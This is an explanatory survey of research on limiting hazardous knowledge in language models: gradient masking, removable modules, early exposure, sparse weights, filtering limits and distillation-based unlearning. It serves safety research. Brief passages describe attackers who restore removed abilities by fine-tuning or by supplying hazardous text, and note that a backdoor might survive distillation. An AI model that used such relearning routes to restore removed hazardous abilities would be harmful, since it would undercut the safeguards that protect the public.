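Filters remove some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. Any hazardous document it misses still updates the whole network during training.

Shilov and colleagues therefore keep all the data and control which weights learn from it. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a form of gradient routing. In a model that should lose biology, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for that subject. The treatment of each text depends on its label:

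| Label | Weights in use | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved only |
| Not biology | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model was trained to work without them on the texts in the middle row, so deleting them does little harm to its performance on other subjects.

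The earlier version of gradient routing, which masked activations, still let hazardous text train the weights that carry the neurons' output onward. It also distorted the gradients of the weights that were supposed to learn. Selective masking computes all the gradients normally, then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero.

To measure how well this works when labels are missing, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

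leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens)

The answer was 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. With a filter, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from every missed document in the ordinary way.

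The low leakage supports absorption, in which a feature built from labeled text also takes up what the model learns from similar unlabeled text. When Shilov and colleagues ran Spanish stories through the trained model without a mask, the reserved weights received the largest gradients relative to their size. This is better evidence than the GRAFT experiments provided, but it is incomplete. The unreserved weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so something other than gradient size must explain why they learned so little Spanish.

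### How fast the early-restricted models relearn

Spanish and English are easy to separate, so Shilov and colleagues also trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. For comparison, one filter removed the biology articles and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

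| Treatment | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter on biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 350 | 92 million |

The full corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as they had missed to catch up, while the model treated with RMU needed only a tenth as much. The filtered models can serve as controls that were never taught biology. The masked model relearned no faster than they did, so it passes the relearning test that most methods applied after pretraining fail.

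The masked model's small lead over the filter on biology articles means little. The masked model was slightly worse at predicting text in general, and when Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally undertrained, the lead disappeared in the later part of fine-tuning. They estimated that masking needs 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The two filters needed no extra computation and slightly improved the model on other subjects, since they left more of the training for those subjects.

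These models are too small to answer the WMDP questions in a meaningful way, so the results concern only how well they predict text.

### Several removable modules in one model

Some users have good reasons to need hazardous knowledge, such as those who develop vaccines. The method of Roland and colleagues, called GRAM, lets a developer serve them from the same model. It adds a small module for each restricted subject to every MLP:

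output = core(h) + Σ m_i × module_i(h)

Here h is the input to the layer, and m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Unlike the experts in REX, the modules learn their subjects from the start, so the developer doesn't have to move old knowledge into them.

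Roland and colleagues tested this in a model with 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Filtering the data would take five pretraining runs to produce one model without any of these subjects and four models with one each. GRAM covers all five cases in one run and performed about as well as filtering.

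The study measured what a model knows by its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With half of the data unlabeled, the average ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Even a perfect filter would leave the ratio well above zero, because general text teaches much of what helps to predict a virology paper, including grammar and common words.

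The separation became clearer as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. Their relearning test was mild, with about half a million tokens per subject. They don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would weaken the separation, which matters because developers put nearly every released model through such training.

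A simpler approach did almost as well as GRAM. The researchers pretrained a model only on the general text, froze it, and then taught each restricted subject to a separate LoRA correction, which the developer can withhold. With complete labels, this approach matched GRAM. With half the labels missing, it was no better than filtering, because the base model had already learned from the unlabeled hazardous text. Performance also suffered when several corrections were active at once, which did not happen with GRAM's modules.

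### Learning that lasts because it came early

Filtering and masking prevent early learning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They gave models some material early and measured how well the models retained it after further training. In the main experiment, they trained a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music until it stopped improving, and then on 200 million tokens about chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part or all of the music data into the web text.

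Right after the music stage, this early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music texts. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more of the music data in pretraining had forgotten clearly less, which a test at the end of post-training would not have shown.

The models with early exposure had seen more music text, which could have explained the result. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, showing every model each music text exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Saving all the music for post-training gave the best performance before the chemistry stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best performance afterwards. Early exposure also helped in models with 1 billion parameters and when one of the stages taught instruction following instead.

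They explain this with a two-layer linear network. Along any one direction in the data, the network multiplies its input by two weights, a × b. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can grow. Suppose a direction matters only for music, with strength β, and music makes up a share α of the pretraining data. The direction's strength in pretraining is then αβ, and the network learns it only if αβ exceeds a threshold. With invented values of β = 50 and a threshold of 0.2, even 1% music is enough, since αβ is 0.5. Without any music, αβ is zero, and both weights stay at zero even through post-training.

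The network can then adapt to music only by changing directions that other subjects also use. Training on chemistry changes those shared directions again and undoes some of the adaptation. A direction that only music uses receives no gradient from chemistry text, so training on chemistry doesn't change what the network stored there.

Real networks are nonlinear and rarely have weights of exactly zero, so post-training can build some new features that this theory rules out. The experiments also measured accidental forgetting rather than deliberate removal. But the results suggest that a late constraint is at a disadvantage in removing pretrained knowledge, because it may have to work through shared features that later training will change again. They may also help explain why Deeb and Roger found birth years added by fine-tuning much easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining.

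A developer who wants a safety behavior to last could therefore include some examples of it in pretraining. In the 135-million-parameter models, using dropout and mixing in 1% general web text during post-training also helped preserve the post-trained ability, on top of early exposure. At 1 billion parameters, the web text did less to preserve that ability, though it still protected general knowledge.

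### Sparse weights from scratch

Constraining a model early can also change the form its computations take. The late sparsity penalty of Draye and colleagues left GPT-2 with fewer attention connections, but it had to reorganize existing circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limited the number of nonzero weights while the circuits were forming. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept during training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

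The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has nine connections. At the opening mark, an early MLP produces one signal that indicates a quotation mark is present and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the next token.

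Deleting only the small circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the rest of the network evidently could not compensate immediately. In ordinary models, other layers often compensate for a deleted part. A developer might therefore find it easier to cut an ability out of a sparse model, but Gao and colleagues did not retrain the models after deletion, so it is unknown how quickly the ability would return. The experiment also doesn't establish that the timing of the limit made the circuits small. Testing this would require imposing the same limit on a finished model and training it for equally long.

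Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models.

One proposal for existing models is to train a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between the activations of the two. In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This method helps locate a computation the ordinary model has already learned, but it doesn't restrict that computation.

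### What filtering can't prevent

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, and a model with a search tool could find such text by itself. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining, made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. The combined defenses still failed against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

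Filtering also seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without any precise information.

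Skills are difficult for a related reason, as a large commercial model shows. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as a model with downloadable weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

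| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The new training would have added 57.2 points, and removing the cyberattack material prevented only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Much of a model's skill at exploiting software is probably general skill at reading code, running it and finding errors, which the company wanted to keep.

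These cuts also came after K3 had already been trained. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so the cuts could limit what the model learned next but could not remove what K3 already knew. They may still have met Moonshot's goal of not pushing the cyber abilities of open models beyond the existing frontier. Moonshot reported that an open model from its competitor DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

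### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

A developer with a finished model can no longer filter its pretraining data, and may not be able to label enough of that data to start again. An intermediate option is distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. Lee and colleagues first apply ordinary unlearning to the finished model, then use it as the teacher for a student with random starting weights.

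This works for the same reason that unlearning alone fails. A loss on outputs creates no pressure to erase a computation that doesn't affect them, or to build one. Suppose the unwanted ability depends on a product u × v, with u = 3 and v = 1 in the original model, the teacher. Training the teacher toward an output of zero, in very small steps, brings v to 0 but leaves u at about 2.83. A student that starts with u = 0.1 and v = 0.2 and is trained toward the same target ends with u at 0 and v at about 0.17. Both models now output zero, but if an attacker trains them to restore the ability, the first gradient step moves the teacher's output more than 250 times as far as the student's, because the teacher's u is still large.

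Lee and colleagues tested this on Korean in their small bilingual model, and on multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract. In both cases, the students relearned the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation text needed no labels.

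The student inherits whatever the teacher still shows. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of the unwanted multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction was only 62%. A teacher trained to spread its probability evenly over possible answers on the unwanted problems got 1.3% of them right and 80% of additions and subtractions. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning. By the same reasoning, a backdoor should carry over to the student if its trigger occurs in the distillation text and might not otherwise, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

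Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which only partly destroys the unlearned model before repairing it:

w_student = (1 − α)w_unlearned + αβN

N is a random value like those used to start a new network, β sets the strength of this noise, and α sets how much of the old weight to replace. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.5, a weight of 0.800 becomes 0.4 × 0.800 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities it should keep.

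Lee and colleagues placed each result on a scale from the unlearned model to one retrained on filtered data:

robustness = (UNDO − unlearned) / (retrained − unlearned)

where each term is the model's performance after a relearning attack. A value of 0 means that UNDO added nothing, and 1 means that the model resists relearning as well as if it had never learned the material. Larger values of α gave more robustness and took more training to repair. For Korean, the relation was roughly linear and α = 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining with 60% to 80% of the computation.

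The amount of noise mattered less than α. Even setting β = 0, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion, could work. This is surprising because shrinking leaves the relative sizes of the weights in a hidden circuit unchanged. Lee and colleagues think the method works because it damages the whole network. The repair then strengthens the computations that the teacher's outputs require, and presumably leaves the hidden ones weak.

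They used this version with α = 0.25 to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained 2-billion-parameter model. It slowed relearning under all the conditions they report, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The 60% to 80% figure comes from their small models, so the compute needed for full robustness in a large one is still uncertain. But many developers already distill their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning before that step adds little compute.
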